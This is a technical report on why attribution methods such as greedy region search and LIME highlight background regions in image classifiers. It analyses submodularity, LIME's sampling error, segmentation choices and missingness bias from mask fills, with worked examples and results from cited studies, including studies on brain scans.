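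Some interactions between regions come only from the scale of the score. A network computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts it into a probability, following an S-shaped curve when there are two classes. Suppose each half of an object adds exactly 4 to the logit, so the halves do not interact on that scale. If the logit is −6 with both halves hidden, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.12 with one half visible and to 0.88 with both, so the halves look complementary. If the logit starts at −2, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 and then to 0.998, so the same halves look redundant. A search that uses probabilities can therefore run into a trap that would not exist with logits.

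### When greedy search has a guarantee

Mathematicians have identified a condition under which greedy insertion cannot go badly wrong. A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\; i \notin T.$$

This is equivalent to requiring that Γ is never positive, for any pair of regions and any set of visible regions. The guarantee also requires the score to be 0 for the empty set and monotone, meaning that revealing a region never lowers it. Under these conditions, a greedy set of *k* regions scores at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) as high as the best set of that size.

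The proof is short. Take the gap between the current score and the best score that *k* regions can reach. Adding all *k* regions of the best set would close the gap, so with diminishing returns at least one of them closes 1/*k* of it on its own. The greedy choice is at least as good. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

of the best score. For two regions the guarantee is stronger than 63%, since (1 − ½)² leaves a gap of at most a quarter.

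The decoy example starts at 0 and is monotone, but it is not submodular, because adding B to the empty set gains nothing while adding B to A gains 0.9. Greedy insertion reaches 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, or 33%, well below the 75% guaranteed when all three conditions hold. Replacing 0.3 with a smaller positive number can bring this percentage arbitrarily close to 0, because the search still picks the background first. The redundancy example meets all the conditions, and greedy insertion finds the best pair, which includes the background. The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so a search can meet it and still highlight regions outside the object.

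Papers on attribution disagree about whether real classifiers satisfy the condition. The first version of *Less is More* (Chen, Liang et al., 2025), which describes the greedy method LIMA, claimed that its objective is submodular and monotone as long as the added region contributes to the explanation. The revised version drops this claim and accepts that regions can be complementary and that distractors can lower the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still states that both of its objectives are submodular and monotone. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) cites the guarantee but concedes that interactions between regions may break its conditions. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (2017) had already described the score of a set of superpixels as "neither monotone nor submodular in general", but still used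 greedy selection because it produced good explanations for a flower classifier.

Gu and colleagues settle the question for one common objective, which rewards a set both for restoring the class score when visible and for lowering it when hidden:

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(V) - G(V \setminus S).$$

Here *V* is the set of all regions and *G(S)* is the class score with only *S* visible. For any pair of regions, the interaction in *F* is the interaction in *G* with *S* visible, minus the interaction in *G* with all the other regions visible instead. Swapping these two sets of visible regions reverses the sign. If diminishing returns hold everywhere, the value and its negative must both be at most zero, so every interaction in *F* is exactly zero. Each region would then have a fixed value, and greedy search would simply sort the regions by value. The proof requires equal weights for the two parts, whereas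 LIMA's first version weighted them 20 to 5. Unequal weights allow some redundancy, but the two-part score still cannot be submodular if any pair of regions is complementary in *G*.

Greedy search can still succeed without the guarantee, as Gu and colleagues stress. The two-sided score checks each region from both directions, which avoids the mistakes in both examples. In the decoy example, the score is 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, so greedy search starts with one half of the object. It then adds the other half, because {A, B} scores 1.5 and {A, C} scores 1.2. In the redundancy example, it also selects both halves, because {A, B} scores 1.8 and {A, C} scores 1.1.

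A combination of the two interactions defeats this score as well. Let D and E be a second object of the same class, with both halves of at least one object needed:

$$f = 0.9\,(AB \text{ or } DE) + 0.1\,C.$$

Revealing A alone has no effect because B is missing, and hiding A alone has no effect because D and E remain. A's two-sided score is therefore 0, as are those of B, D and E, while the background scores 0.2. Occlusion, greedy deletion and both versions of greedy insertion all choose the background first. The linear fit still ranks the objects above the background, with about 0.34 for each half and 0.1 for the background.

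Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for this structure in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each one into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the rest was black or heavily blurred. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of the photographs. About 11% to 18%, depending on the search method, had two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common. The paper also reports an average of 1.6 to 1.9 such sets per image, but its breakdown, in which 79% to 87% of images had only one, implies an average closer to 1.2. Complete duplication of the evidence therefore seems to affect a minority of photographs, although the searches did not try every combination and may have missed some sets.

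Further evidence comes from how much the score rises at each step of greedy search. If the score is monotone and submodular, no step can gain more than the one before it. In the decoy example the gains are 0.3, 0 and 0.6, so the score cannot be both. Gu and colleagues plotted the score curves of two models on the same image. The gains mostly shrank for Grounding DINO, an object detector, with local exceptions. They tended to grow for Florence-2, a model that processes both images and text, which suggests complementary regions. One image is not enough to tell how common either pattern is.

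Chen and colleagues counted large jumps in such curves over 1,000 correctly classified images per model. Changes of more than 0.5 from a single added region were more common in large models trained on web data than in models trained on ImageNet. A large rise is weak evidence of interaction, because one region may contain most of the evidence. Large drops are more informative because they show that the score is not monotone. These drops were more common when the model had misclassified the image.

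### Exhaustive and hierarchical search

Trying every set of regions would avoid all of these traps, but the number of sets doubles with each additional region. Sixty regions have about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ subsets, and scoring them all at 1,000 masked images per second would take about 36 million years. Limiting the search to sets of five leaves about 5.5 million, which would take an hour and a half for one photograph, while greedy insertion finds its first five regions by scoring 290 masked images. There are 75 billion sets of ten, and scoring them would take more than two years.

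Shitole and colleagues therefore used an existing attention map to select the ten most promising of 49 patches before trying combinations. If that map misses half of the object, the exhaustive search cannot recover the missing half. Other algorithms widen the search by following several candidate sets or choosing partly at random. In one example from *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* (2017), a randomised variant selected a dog's whole head, while standard greedy search selected the nose and a small part of the body.

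Hierarchical search saves runs by starting with large blocks. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) describes the basic rule, which is to divide the blocks with the strongest effect on the output into smaller ones and ignore those that have none. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, use a version of it called WaFR for microscope slides with billions of pixels:

1. WaFR covers each of 16 large squares in turn and records the change in the class score.
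2. It selects the squares whose change exceeds a set fraction of the largest change at that level.
3. It divides each selected square into four and repeats the process until the squares are small enough or the budget runs out.
4. It covers random combinations of regions 127 times and fits a linear model to rank whatever the search left undivided.

On whole slides, WaFR needed a median of only 176 runs. It saves runs by assuming that a square with little effect contains nothing important. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be false when evidence is redundant or distant regions interact.

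The redundancy example applies to a slide with two tumours, either of which is enough for a positive result. If the tumours lie in different squares, covering either one changes nothing, so the search instead divides a background square whose effect of 0.1 is the largest. If the tumours share a square, covering it lowers the score by 0.9, and the search divides it. At the next level, covering only one tumour again has no effect, so the search has found the right area but cannot locate either tumour.

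The random combinations in the last step offer some protection because some of them cover both tumours at once. But WaFR ranks the small squares that the search found to have a positive effect ahead of everything it ranks with the linear model, so a background patch that the search had narrowed down could still rank above both tumours in the final map.

*Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) divides the image into four superpixels and tests all 15 ways of masking one or more of them, then repeats this inside each superpixel it refines. Some of these masks hide two copies of the evidence at once, so the method can detect when superpixels in the same group contain redundant evidence. The same test would take 255 masks for eight superpixels and 65,535 for 16.

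## Theory and repeat runs: how LIME's estimate puts weight on the background

LIME does not search, so the local traps that affect greedy methods cannot explain its highlights. When LIME gives a background region a positive coefficient, that coefficient is the value it would converge to with unlimited masks, plus the error from scoring only a limited number. Using more masks reduces the error but does not change the value LIME converges to.

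### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's image coefficients approach fixed values as the number of masks grows, for any classifier with bounded scores. The value for region *j* is

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Big( \sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x_z)] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x_z)] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f(x_z)] \Big).$$

Here π is the weight of a random mask and *z_j* is 1 when region *j* is visible. The constants *c_d*, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the width ν of the weighting function. The last term corrects for a slight dependence between regions that the weights introduce. Coin flips decide independently whether each region is visible, but a mask's weight depends on how many regions it hides.

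When all masks weigh the same, the constants become ¼, −½, 1 and 0. The formula then reduces to the one from the start of the report, the mean score with region *j* visible minus the mean score with it hidden. A region that never changes the score, whatever else is visible, therefore gets exactly zero.

Garreau and Mardaoui also work out the coefficients for a simple shape detector, a classifier that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape fits inside one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over *p* regions, each gets 1/2^(*p*−1) under equal weights. (The paper's text has 1/2^*p*, which contradicts its result for a single region.) The coefficients shrink as the object is segmented into more pieces, from 0.5 each for two pieces to 0.06 for five and 0.008 for eight.

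The proof doesn't show that LIME's default of 1,000 masks is enough. The number of masks it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and with exp(4/ν²). For 60 regions and the default width ν, the product of these two factors alone is about 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor in such cases, so a realistic error estimate has to come from ordinary statistics.

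### Credit for features the model uses elsewhere

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME can credit irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. These conditions rule out two common explanations for a bad attribution, dependence between features and approximation error. They make the same criticism of local Shapley values, which measure how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Their premise is that a sound method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does.

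Their counterexample is a model with a switch:

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0, \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

Take an input for which *X*₆ is negative, *X*₁ is 0.2 and *X*₃ is 0.8, and suppose that every feature varies evenly between −1 and 1. The model doesn't use *X*₃ for this prediction. But in half of the orders, *X*₃ becomes known while the sign of *X*₆ is still unknown, so knowing *X*₃ changes the expected prediction. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.8/4 = 0.2. *X*₁, which the model does use, has a smaller value of 0.2 × ¾ = 0.15.

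Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for Shapley values, covering models made of linear pieces. For LIME they have only simulations so far. They built three models with switches. For each input, they took as many top-ranked features as the model used and counted how many of them the model had not used. LIME's error rate was 47% to 57%, and that of local Shapley values was 56% to 70%. In the simplest model, picking two of the five candidate features at random would give an error rate of 60%. Their own method, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter and averages importance within each group. Its error rate was 3% to 33%, but these models suit it well because they consist of such groups.

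In this argument, "irrelevant" means only that a feature doesn't matter for the input in question. *X*₃ is irrelevant in this sense, but it drives the prediction whenever *X*₆ is positive. A feature that the model never uses gets a Shapley value of exactly zero by the paper's formula. The paper also says that credit can go to "globally irrelevant" features, but it counts a feature as globally important only if it helps to set the borders between the linear pieces, which *X*₃ does not. One of the LIME illustrations shows nonzero coefficients for *X*₁ and *X*₃ in a version of the model where, according to the printed settings, both are multiplied by zero. If those settings are right, neither feature can affect any prediction, and the example shows estimation error rather than a flaw in what LIME estimates.

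The experiments use tables of numbers, but the same mechanism applies to images. In the decoy example, the water got its LIME coefficient from masks in which the boat was incomplete, just as *X*₃ gets its credit from inputs in which the switch is set the other way. This supports one explanation for highlighted background, which is that the classifier responds to a region in some masked pictures even though the region makes no difference in the complete picture. This explanation doesn't cover highlights on a patch that the classifier ignores in every masked picture.

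### The error from a limited number of masks

Such a patch can still get a positive coefficient by chance. LIME's surrogate predicts a score for each masked image, and the actual score differs from the prediction by some residual. Call the standard deviation of these residuals *s*. Coin flips split the *n* masks into two halves, one with the patch visible and one with it hidden, and the patch's coefficient is roughly the difference between the average residuals of the two halves. Its standard error is

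$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2} + \frac{s^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.013. But LIME displays the largest coefficients, so the relevant error is the largest one among the irrelevant regions. With 60 such regions, the largest error averages about 2.3 standard errors above zero, or 0.03.

| Masks | Standard error | Largest of 20 irrelevant regions | Largest of 60 irrelevant regions |
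|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

All rows assume *s* = 0.2 and equal weights. LIME's default weights hardly change the result, because with 60 regions most masks get similar weights. Using the default weights is equivalent to discarding about 4% of the masks.

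An *s* of 0.2 seems realistic. In *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020) found that LIME's surrogate explained between 35% and 74% of the variance in the scores of Google's Inception network on six photographs. If the scores of the masked images have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the surrogate explains half of the variance, *s* is about 0.21.

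Interactions increase *s* because a linear surrogate cannot fit them. For the toy classifier that needs both A and B, *s* is 0.25 even with unlimited masks. Under equal weights, a background region's coefficient still converges to zero, but the interaction between A and B makes the estimate noisier for every region in the picture. So a classifier that responds only to the object can still produce large chance coefficients on the background.

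The problem gets worse when the classifier needs many regions at once. Suppose it outputs 1 only when eight particular regions out of 60 are visible. About four masks in 1,000 show all eight, and the others all score 0. Each of the eight regions is visible in all four successful masks, but an irrelevant region has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four. On average, about three of the 52 irrelevant regions will therefore get roughly the same coefficient as the eight the classifier uses.

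Some medical studies use far fewer masks than the default. Gaur, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Driven Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Brain Tumour Status*, used 150 masks to explain a classifier of MRI scans. Quickshift divided their two example scans into 22 and 24 regions. With *s* = 0.2, the standard error of a coefficient would be 0.033, and the largest coefficient among 20 irrelevant regions would reach about 0.06 by chance. Gaur and colleagues present the highlighted regions as playing a major role in the classification. They don't report the size of the coefficients or a second run, so it is unclear which of these regions LIME would highlight again.

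### Displaying the top five

The usual display colours the five regions with the largest positive coefficients but leaves out the numbers, so users can't compare a coefficient of 0.03 that arose by chance with a real one of 0.3. If they could, the chance coefficient would do little harm.

Suppose the classifier responds to two regions of a brain scan, both inside the tumour, and ignores the other 58. Roughly half of those 58 get a positive coefficient by chance, which is enough to fill the remaining three places. With 1,000 masks and *s* = 0.2, the three largest of these coefficients are typically between 0.02 and 0.03. If 20 of the 58 regions lie in the black border, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the three chosen regions does too.

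Using more masks does not solve this. With 100,000 masks, the chance coefficients would be ten times smaller, but the display would still fill five places. Anyone comparing the result with a radiologist's outline would count three false positives in every scan, even though the classifier used only the tumour and LIME estimated its coefficients well.

Other display rules can help. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) shows at most three regions, and only those whose coefficient is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean coefficient. When one region clearly dominates, it raises this cutoff above the chance coefficients. When no region matters, the cutoff shrinks along with the coefficients, and about 7% of purely random values pass it. With 21 regions, that is between one and two on average, so the rule can still highlight noise.

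Basing the cutoff on the sampling error would avoid this problem. In the example with 1,000 masks, showing only coefficients above 0.04, a little over three standard errors, would keep all 58 irrelevant regions off the map in about 95% of scans. The map would then sometimes show two regions, or none.

### The black-border test

The black border of a medical scan can show directly how much of a highlight is noise. Masking a uniform border patch with its own colour changes no pixels, so any classifier must return the same score with or without the mask. Clear weight on such a patch therefore comes from LIME's estimate, not from the model.

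To run the test:

1. Subtract the fill from the original image inside the border patch. Every pixel must be exactly zero, or the classifier has something to respond to.
2. Run LIME and note the coefficients of all patches that pass the first step.
3. Compare the coefficients elsewhere in the image with these. A region inside the brain whose coefficient is no larger than those of the border patches could owe its rank to noise as well.

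The patches that pass serve as blank controls. Their true effect is known to be zero, so the spread of their coefficients measures the sampling error for that image and classifier, which removes the need to guess *s*.

Distance weighting is the one complication. LIME treats a mask that hides the border patch as further from the original and gives it a lower weight, even though hiding the patch doesn't change the picture. The patch's coefficient can then include a small contribution from interactions between other regions, even with unlimited masks. For the classifier that needs both A and B, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula with the default weights gives an irrelevant third region a coefficient of 0.008. This falls to about 0.001 when the image has ten regions and to about 0.00001 when it has 60. The sampling error for the same classifier with 1,000 masks is 0.016, more than a thousand times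 the coefficient for 60 regions. Distance weighting can therefore matter in toy examples with a few regions, but hardly matters in a real scan.

The test suits many brain-scan studies because black is a common fill. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues use a black fill in a tool that shows how LIME's explanations of a brain-tumour classifier change with LIME's settings. They warn that the same fill may affect an almost uniform region differently from a textured one. They also crop each scan to the outline of the skull before training, which removes much of the border and leaves fewer patches to test.

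The off-tissue region that Xie and colleagues presented as a trap doesn't pass the first step. Hiding it lowered the class probability, so the picture must have changed, and the highlight cannot be sampling error alone. Pasvantis and Protopapadakis could have used the test on the patches that LIME highlighted outside the brain, to separate those that the network could not have responded to from those that it might have.

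### Variation between repeat runs

Running LIME again on the same image with new random masks shows the sampling error directly. Knab and colleagues ran LIME 16 times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with 256 masks per run and about 21 regions per photograph. With standard LIME, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.012 between runs, depending on how the image was divided into regions.

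By the formula above, a standard deviation of 0.011 with 256 masks corresponds to *s* ≈ 0.09, less than half the value assumed in the table, perhaps because the class scores had less room to vary. In one photograph from the paper, of a dog with a guitar, the classifier's top class had a probability of only 0.31. If a classifier has few classes and is nearly certain about a scan, its score can swing between 0 and 1 when regions disappear, so its *s* may well be larger. With *s* = 0.09 and the default 1,000 masks, the largest weight among 60 irrelevant regions would be about 0.013.

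The variation also affects some of the regions users see more than others, which the average does not show. A region with a coefficient of 0.5 will appear in every run, but the candidates for fifth place may differ by only 0.002, so a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough to change which one appears each time. A background patch that appears in one run but not the next is probably noise. If it appears in every run, it needs another explanation, such as a decoy effect or a fill that introduces features of its own.

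Comparing LIME with a method that uses no random masks gives a rough idea of how much of its top five is not due to random sampling. Garreau and Mardaoui used integrated gradients, which fades the image into the fill and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. They summed the result over LIME's regions for 1,000 photographs and compared the top five regions with LIME's. The overlap, which is the number of shared regions divided by the number in either list, was 0.35 to 0.43 for three standard networks. That is about three shared regions out of five, against fewer than one for a random choice. Sampling error explains only part of the disagreement, because the two methods also measure different things. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer on small images, and it fell as the networks got deeper.

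Changing a setting can also alter LIME's estimate more than drawing new masks does. Amoukou and Brunel halved the width of LIME's weighting function for a model of credit risk, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these may have been close enough to zero for sampling error alone to flip them. The data were tabular, with 20 features, so the percentage is weak evidence about images, where the weights work differently.

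### More masks or different masks

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to use more masks, but the error falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. With *s* = 0.2, keeping the largest of 60 irrelevant coefficients below 0.01 on average takes about 8,600 masks, nearly nine times the default.

Three variants of LIME try to improve on it. SLIME estimates how many masks a stable explanation needs, BayLIME adds prior knowledge, and GLIME changes how LIME draws the masks. Knab and colleagues compared all three with the original at 256 masks, which removes SLIME's main advantage, and ran BayLIME without prior knowledge to keep the comparison fair. The standard deviations differed by at most 0.001, so these variants offer little benefit over the original when they use the same number of masks and no prior knowledge.

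LIME decides at random whether to hide each region, independently of the others. Shi and colleagues argue that this produces unrealistic pictures, because neighbouring regions often belong to the same object. Their method, MPS-LIME, links every pair of regions that touch, and each masked image shows a single region, two that touch, or three that all touch each other. On six photographs, the surrogate model explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the scores, and the runtime fell from 224–265 seconds to 91–155 seconds.

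The better fit is less impressive than it sounds because the two surrogates were fitted to different masked images. MPS-LIME's images show at most three regions, so a linear model has few interactions to miss. A classifier that needs four regions at once would score 0 on all of them, and MPS-LIME would find nothing. The method lists all the permitted combinations instead of drawing them at random, so two runs with the same regions should agree. Shi and colleagues did not test this, and agreement between runs would not show that the explanation is correct.

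Their measurements also show that LIME's surrogate predicted a probability above 1 for the complete photograph in four of the six cases, and as high as 1.67 for a butterfly that the network had given 0.94. The surrogate had been fitted to half-hidden pictures, where an additional region raised the score a great deal. In the complete picture, many regions repeat evidence already present, so they add less. Drawing more masks of the same kind would not correct the overestimate.

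### Changing the regions

LIME can only attribute importance to whole regions produced by the segmentation. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) notes that automatic superpixels sometimes combine different objects, especially in medical images, and that noise can change their boundaries. If a region contains a strip of tumour and a larger area of black border, and the classifier responds to the strip, LIME highlights the whole region. Most of the highlighted pixels are then false positives, because they lie outside the annotated tumour and the classifier does not respond to them, even though LIME has identified the correct region.

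LIMEcraft lets the user draw or upload an outline and divides the areas inside and outside it separately, so no region crosses the line. An outline of the head would keep tissue out of the border patches, which would also make the black-border test easier to apply. An outline of the tumour is riskier because it makes the highlights follow the radiologist's drawing more closely, so part of any improvement in overlap would come from the drawing itself.

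Knab and colleagues automate the step with DSEG-LIME. It uses Segment Anything, a large model that outlines the objects it finds in a picture:

1. Segment Anything proposes segments from a grid of 32 × 32 points, and DSEG-LIME discards those smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Overlapping segments form a tree, so that a car, for example, contains its doors and windscreen.
3. The top level of the tree supplies the regions, and any leftover pixels join the nearest one.
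4. LIME runs as usual. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME divides the most important regions into their parts and runs LIME again.

This helps because evidence that quickshift might spread over eight regions can fall into one. For a shape detector, that raises the coefficient from 0.008 to 1. A photograph with 21 regions instead of 60 also has fewer irrelevant regions that could appear on the map.

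Knab and colleagues adjusted four standard segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as DSEG-LIME. They ran each algorithm with LIME and the three variants, so the results below are ranges.

| Test, on 100 photographs | DSEG-LIME | Four standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged after replacing the less relevant regions | 62–64 | 17–36 |
| Class changed after hiding the highlighted regions | 72–74 | 33–44 |
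| Class unchanged with only the highlighted regions visible | 73–77 | 64–79 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.010 | 0.011–0.012 |

DSEG-LIME did much better on the first two tests, but Watershed, one of the standard algorithms, slightly outperformed it on the third. The variation between runs hardly changed, so the gains come from the shape of the regions rather than a steadier estimate. DSEG-LIME's highlights were also larger, scoring 0.17 to 0.18 on the paper's measure of size against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. Hiding a larger area is more likely to change the class, which probably explains part of its lead in the second test.

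Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate the explanations of 20 photographs. DSEG-LIME received an average of 4.16 out of 5, and the other algorithms averaged between 1.99 and 3.25. People may prefer a neatly outlined dog even if the classifier responded only to its ears. The rest of the dog would then be a false positive with respect to the model, but comparing the explanation with the dog's annotated outline could not reveal the error because it lies inside the outline.

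The gain is uncertain for medical scans because all these figures come from everyday photographs, in which Segment Anything can find separate objects. Knab and colleagues caution that traditional segmentation may work better where recognising the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge. A tumour with blurred edges inside similar-looking tissue could well be such a case.

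## Experiments that change what fills a hidden region

Sampling error can make LIME highlight background that the classifier ignores. The fill can cause a different error, where the classifier responds to the patch covering a background region rather than to the loss of the background. Painting a grey patch over the sky removes some sky and adds a grey patch, so a drop in the class score does not show which change caused it.

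### When the fill adds a pattern

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph of a freight car that ResNet-50 classified correctly with a probability of 0.832. When a grey square covered part of the car, the probability fell to 0.391. When LIME's grey regions covered the background and left the car in view, it fell to 0.003. Either the network depended on the scenery far more than on the car, or the grey patches had made the photograph resemble something other than a freight car.

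The labels the network gave to other masked photographs support the second explanation. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 masks each. For about 20.5% of the masked images, the network's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), although the photographs came from many classes. Halmazňa (2026) likewise found in *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* that a large covered area can look like a jigsaw puzzle or a band-aid.

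When a grey patch itself lowers the class probability, LIME gives the region it covers a positive coefficient. If every grey patch lowered the probability by 0.01, each background region would have a true coefficient of 0.01. An equal drop for every region would leave the ranking unchanged, but the drop probably depends on how much the patch stands out. In a brain scan, a mid-grey patch stands out most against the black border, so a grey fill could rank border regions above those inside the head.

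LIME also becomes less stable when the network reacts strongly to the fill. If nearly all masked images score close to zero, LIME has little to fit, and the map changes with each new set of masks. Agarwal and Nguyen saw this with a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog. The network assigned the label "paper towel" to four of the five masked versions they show.

### When the fill hides too little

The opposite failure occurs when the fill resembles what it replaces, as with a black fill on a black border. In Halmazňa's example, a black dog stays visible under a black fill and so looks unimportant. Background regions can then replace it among the top five regions.

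A fill can also cover the object but leave its outline. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether a second network, Inception-v3, still recognised it:

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

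Blur leaves the most evidence behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. *Hide and Seek* (2026) points out that blur largely preserves a region's average colour. It also adds a white fill option for content that is already close to black.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested a photograph of a band-aid with eight simple fills, including black and the mean colours of the hidden region, the whole image and the neighbouring regions. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. Lindl and colleagues suggest that such fills fail when they match the original colour or when the region's shape reveals its content. The flat patches may also have looked like more band-aids. The result comes from one photograph, which the researchers chose because LIME's default fill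 had failed on it.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term missingness bias for errors that arise when a model reacts to the fill instead of the remaining image. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes each one as a separate unit called a token. They blacked out the hidden patches for the ResNet because it needs a complete grid of pixels. For the transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so no fill was needed.

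The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and patches of 16 × 16 pixels. When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original class. The transformer's prediction stayed the same until much more of the image was missing, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

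These results compare two networks as well as two ways of hiding patches, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. The same black patches biased the transformer less than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so both the network and the way patches are hidden matter. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers with dropped tokens classify correctly.

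Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength. They measured the overlap between the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours, again on 10,000 photographs. The ResNet's top patches overlapped hardly more than random choices would. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, an overlap of 0.05. The transformer's top patches overlapped completely, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour.

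Some of the ResNet's disagreement may be sampling error, because 1,000 masks are few for 196 patches. The bias weakened with very large patches, and the 60 regions LIME usually uses average about three times the size of these patches. The near-random agreement may therefore overstate how much the fill matters in ordinary use. But the bias remained significant when Jain and colleagues blacked out 50 irregular superpixels in images with more than 130.

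Missingness bias also undermines the tests meant to detect bad explanations. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from the ResNet's images using four rankings: the ResNet's own LIME explanation, the explanations of a separately trained copy and of the transformer, and a random ranking. All four changed the prediction at about the same rate. After they retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, its own explanation performed best in this test. Its LIME maps also seemed to favour the foreground more, though Jain and colleagues judged this by eye. Retraining accustoms the network to masked images, but it also produces a different network from the one a user wanted to explain.

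### Medical scans

More recent experiments found the same bias in medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested a vision transformer on brain MRI, chest X-rays and breast tissue slides, using black patches to cover parts of the images. In one brain scan, covering irrelevant areas changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

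This shift would produce the highlights that puzzle users. If any black patch makes a scan look healthier, LIME gives positive coefficients to irrelevant tissue when it explains the tumour class. When it explains the "healthy" class, the same regions should get negative coefficients. Comparing the two explanations would be a simple check for this bias. Border patches that are already completely black would be unaffected.

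Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class *c* on masked and on complete images:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{complete}}(c)}.$$

This measure is zero when the class frequencies match. It is imperfect for tumours because masks sometimes cover the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer.

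Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits *z* with a linear formula, *Wz* + *b*. They choose *W* and *b* so that a masked image gets the same prediction as the complete one. The correction reduced the measured bias and often matched or outperformed retraining the network. It also improved LIME's results on brain MRI in a test of whether the highlighted regions alone preserve the original confidence. However, a correction that restores the original prediction on masked images would help almost any ranking pass this test. The test also does not use tumour outlines, so it is unclear whether LIME highlighted fewer irrelevant regions.

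### Generated fills

In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen introduced LIME-G, which fills the hidden regions with plausible content from an inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. The rest of LIME stays the same. They made the same change to occlusion with a sliding patch and tested both methods on 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

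| Measure (lower is better) | Occlusion, grey | Occlusion, generated | LIME, grey | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 41.9% | 38.95% | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.158 |

To measure localisation error, they drew a box around the strongest part of each map and counted a failure if the box's overlap with the annotated box was below 0.5. LIME-G lowered the error by only 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that the grey fill was not the main reason LIME's boxes missed the object, although this measure is coarse and can miss a stray patch in the background. The deletion scores improved more, but the deletion test also uses a grey fill. LIME and LIME-G performed about equally on a third measure, the saliency metric.

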